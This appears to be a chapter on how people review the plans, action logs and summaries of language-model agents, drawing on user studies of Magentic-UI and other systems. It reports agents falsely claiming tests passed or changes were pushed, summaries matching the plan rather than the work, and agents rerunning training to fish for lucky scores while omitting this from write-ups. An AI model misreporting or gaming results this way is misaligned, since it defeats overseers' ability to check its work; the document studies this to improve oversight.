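Researchers who describe humans and machines as teams generally mean something limited. Holder and colleagues, for example, require only shared goals and interdependent work. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation then in use or foreseeable could enter fully into the compacts people make with each other. They thought machines might eventually be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking language literally and having little sense of what others need. In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity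 to develop practical design questions, such as when an agent should offer or ask for help.

This is a good reason for designers to use the idea of a teammate, since they might otherwise never ask what the robot needs to learn from the rescuer, but it is a weaker reason to use the word "teammate" with operators, who may never read the definition. Designers can analyse interdependence without calling anything a teammate, as in the rubble table.

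Whatever people call the robot, it can't be held responsible if its display shows another 40 seconds and the slab falls early. The rescue service should decide beforehand who tests the countdown, who may order a lift, and who answers for the result if that happens.

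## Reviewing the plans and action records of language-model agents

A language-model agent is software in which a language model chooses one action after another, such as opening a web page, running a command or editing a file. Its user is usually doing something else while it works, unlike a rescuer who stands next to a robot and can see what it does. The user may come back an hour later to an answer and a long record of how the agent reached it, and then has to decide whether the answer is right.

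### What the agent shows its user

Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research interface for a web-browsing agent, has most of the usual features. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested it with tasks such as calculating how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. The table shows what each part of the interface might contain for that task.

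| Part | Contents | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, before the work starts | Find the ticket prices, find the pass prices, compare the cost of four visits | A forecast of the agent's actions, which the user can edit |
| Running log and view of the browser | The current step, the stated reason for it and the open web page | Live display, which the system keeps as a record with screenshots |
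| Request for approval | *Buy these passes?* | Live display, just before an action the agent can't undo |
| Final summary | The saving, and a short account of the method | Explanation |

A user who leaves and returns needs both a live display and an explanation of what the agent did in the meantime. The live display shows whether the agent has finished, is waiting for approval or is still working. But if the agent guessed a ticket price 20 minutes ago, its browser now looks the same as if it had found the real one. The model writes the reasons recorded in the log, and they may not accurately reflect why it acted.

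### Checking the plan

Reviewing a plan lets the user correct the agent before it acts, much like the briefings Miller recommends. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent did six everyday tasks in a simulation, including paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. Some people could edit its plans, some could approve or change each action as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

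The researchers rated three of the agent's original plans as flawed and three as sound. People who could not edit the plans trusted both kinds about equally. Between 79% and 97% of them trusted each flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each sound one. The researchers measured calibrated trust as the share of plans that people rightly trusted or distrusted, and it was about 0.50 in every group. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also have scored 0.50.

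On average, editing slightly lowered the quality of the plans, from 3.8 on a five-point scale to 3.6 or 3.7, because people often made sound plans worse. With no further human involvement, the agent set the alarms correctly 95% of the time from its own plan and 75% of the time when people could edit the plan. Editing did help with a currency task, where the plan had combined two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. Success rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

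The trust score is too harsh because the researchers asked people whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. The agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time without help, even though its plan counted as flawed. The travel plan had the top rating, but the agent produced a correct itinerary only 6% of the time, usually because it chose an unsuitable option while carrying out the plan. Someone who distrusted the travel plan was therefore probably right about the outcome, but their answer was scored as wrong.

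Nobody could have found the travel error by reading the plan. Checking each action gave people a better chance, and the success rate rose to about 23%. More than three-quarters of the itineraries were still wrong, even though a person had approved or changed every step. These rates are out of date because GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, but a better model's plan would still come before the choices the agent makes along the way.

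### Errors that people left in

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | Example of an error |
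|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the basket held two |
| List a website's tuna appetisers | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetiser recipes |
| Work out the saving on aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price it could not find |

The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants found this out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

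Participants found the log long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. But a shorter log would not have prevented every mistake. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

Some participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. One saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. The researchers adjusted their marking when people changed the task, so the error counts don't just reflect these changes.

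### Why a reasonable process misled people

For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand and tested them on tasks the agent had already finished:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary described the answer and the method in a paragraph, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked off those the agent had met, and listed the assumptions it had made.

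In the aquarium task, a requirement might be that the total covers four visits, and an assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington. Participants judged whether each answer was correct or incorrect, or could say they had too little information to tell. The researchers accepted this last response as right for some tasks.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
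|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Finding the ticket price and the pass price and comparing them is a sensible way to do the aquarium task, but in one of those steps the agent used an estimate instead of a real price. A reader can confirm that the steps make sense without learning whether the agent carried them out properly.

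Participants also used the agent's process to catch mistakes, so hiding it is not the answer. One saw from the sequence of steps that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had a child. Others found the specification hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them. Participants opened the original log eight times when using the specification, four times when using the flowchart and twice when using the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore have come from the log.

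The difference may also have come from the tasks. Each kind of summary had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the mistakes in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four with a copy of the original display and four with a new one that added requirements, assumptions and highlighted evidence to the log. Clicking a requirement took them to the relevant text and screenshot. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

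| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

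- Time to catch an error: −0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12.
- Overall accuracy: 0.18, from −0.52 to 0.94.
- Confidence when people missed an error: 0.85, from 0.01 to 1.88.

The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have made people faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is one of several comparisons in the study. Both calculations also treat each judgement as if it came from a different person, but the same 12 people made them all, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

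Small studies like these are useful for finding out how people go wrong. They show that competent users accept wrong answers after looking at the evidence, and the participants' explanations suggest why. But the studies give only imprecise estimates of how often this happens. Participants caught 13 errors in 24 judgements, and even if those judgements were independent, the long-run rate of catching errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. A display that raised the rate by 20 percentage points could easily have shown no clear benefit.

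The accuracy result matches the larger experiments on automated advice, in which better displays mostly helped people accept good recommendations. The new display's entire gain came from people accepting two more right answers. It may also have helped little because people could look things up themselves with either display, and many repeated the task in the browser.

The ticks beside the requirements may have raised confidence without good reason. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. One participant treated the checklist as another reasonable-looking process, accepting an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

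### The summary the agent writes

Outside such experiments, many users read only the agent's final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made four claims about its work. On average, the message referred to about one action in 11.

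An agent's report on its work can leave out actions, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log, but the claims it does make should be true. One agent reported "All tests pass" although its log contained searches through the test files but no test run. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no command to do so.

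False reports that tests passed are especially worrying because some programmers rely on tests alone to check agents' work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who found code written by agents hard to review. Some dealt with this by treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its final message tended to resemble the plan more than the work. That would mislead a user who had approved the plan. But the finding is partly an artifact of the measure. If every planned step appears in the log in order, the message can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so only sessions that departed from the plan could show the effect.

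The research group Epoch AI found misleading summaries in a harder task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, tried to invent a better way to train language models. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. In its working record, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were.

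Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They note that the write-ups' claims of novelty weren't directly untrue. The write-ups misled mainly by leaving out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, which a reader could not have discovered by checking each sentence. The researchers had to check every result, which took away much of the benefit of delegating the work.

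### Who the record is for

A complete log would have exposed the repeated training runs, but few users could read one from start to finish. People who build agents face the same conflict between detail and comprehension. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems.

These builders disagreed about what such systems should reveal, partly because they had different readers in mind. One wanted to see what each agent knew at every moment, since a mistake in what one agent knew could spread to the others. Another thought a short account of the system's workings, strengths and weaknesses would serve users better. Those concerned with compliance wanted to trace how the system had used data. Naik and colleagues warn that the detail developers need can overwhelm users, and that a simplified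 view can hide what an auditor needs.

A partial solution is to keep one full record and give each group its own view of it. The system has to save this record before anyone asks for it because, as one builder observed, people usually don't care about such information until something goes wrong. Designers still have to decide what the user's view should contain. The Magentic-UI participants needed the detail to find mistakes but could not absorb all of it, so the conflict exists even for a single reader.

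### Many agents and day-long tasks

In the third Magentic-UI study, people took an average of 221 seconds to judge an answer with the new display. At that rate, someone whose agents finished 20 such tasks an hour would need 74 minutes to review an hour's work and might still miss nearly half of the wrong answers. Some people already delegate far more than they could read. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

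Users who review an agent's work have to choose what to check. Several participants in a study of Magentic-UI checked the action record only when something in the answer seemed unlikely. This saves time, but it misses mistakes that give a plausible result, such as a slightly wrong ticket price.

Requests for approval also become less useful as their number grows. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that repeated requests burden people, and that handing a decision to a person doesn't work if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. A user who returns from another task to find *Buy these passes?* has to recall which family, visits and prices it concerns. An approval request should therefore include the facts the decision depends on, especially any the agent has estimated.

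The evidence is harder to find when tasks are longer. *AgentHorizon* (2026) describes reviews where someone may have to check details scattered across hundreds of screenshots and log entries, for example to confirm that an agent shared a sensitive file with the right people. The record often contains the necessary evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs (about 63% of all failed runs), no agent acted on it.

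A better display can help people find such facts. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard for supervising several agents, with separate views of their actions, files and use of time. Eight people answered questions about finished runs in an average of 90 seconds with 93% accuracy, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. The questions covered details such as which files the agent had produced, and participants had instructions on where to look, whereas a reviewer seldom knows in advance which fact will matter.

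Experts also have difficulty reviewing agents' work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. Research & Development World reports that the reviewers rejected both results, complaining of unsupported conclusions and impenetrable prose. One called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The reviewers had already worked on the same questions, which most people who delegate research to an agent won't have done.

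### Stating assumptions

Mirsky and colleagues argue that users should be able to identify an agent's assumptions, challenge them and see how that would change the conclusion. For the aquarium task, the summary could read, "I assumed you live outside Washington. I estimated the child's ticket price because I could not find it." The family could then correct the first assumption if it is wrong and look up the ticket price.

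Listing the agent's assumptions is probably the most useful addition for tasks where the user knows something the agent doesn't. Two participants in the second Magentic-UI study used the listed assumptions to find errors. But the researchers wrote those lists by hand, and an agent can list only the assumptions it detects. When the list was short or empty, some participants in the third study suspected that something was missing.

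Asking about every assumption during the work would bring back constant interruptions. Participants liked it when the agent asked questions, and two wanted it to collect them into a single interruption. The agent could ask about assumptions that would substantially change the result and list the others at the end.

### Linking claims to evidence

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest treating claims about actions differently from claims about results. For example, the claim *Edited the price calculator* needs a link to the edit, while *All tests pass* needs a link to the test run that confirmed it. If no such run exists, the display should mark the claim. Ordinary software can check for the run in the log without asking the agent. This check would have caught the false report, although passing tests don't prove that the code does what the user wanted.

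Claims that name no file or command are harder to match with evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to match these claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found no support in the log for 63 of the claims, but the model had accepted 37 of them. A display that relied on the model would have shown evidence for many claims that the log did not support.

Even accurate links can create false confidence, as the Magentic-UI results suggest. Drawing attention to what is missing would be safer. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other summaries suggested "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". A display could put unmet and unknown requirements at the top and leave confirmed ones unmarked.

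### Having another agent check

If people can't review everything, another agent could check the work first. Zhao and colleagues' dashboard includes an automated manager that turns a task into a list of criteria, looks for evidence in the log and files, and sends the agent back if something is missing. In a test with 15 required files, one such check raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scoring covered only whether the files existed, so it doesn't show that the manager can spot a wrong number inside one.

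A checker that sees only what the first agent saw will tend to miss the same mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites earlier work showing that such checkers add little. In the paper's own examples, the checker approved work without examining the fact that mattered, such as where a claim came from or whether the agent had done what the user asked. In the aquarium example, a useful checker would open the official price list instead of rereading the agent's notes.

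The user still has to know how often the checker is wrong. They can find out by redoing a few randomly chosen finished tasks each week, including some that the checker approved and that look fine, without reading the agent's account first.
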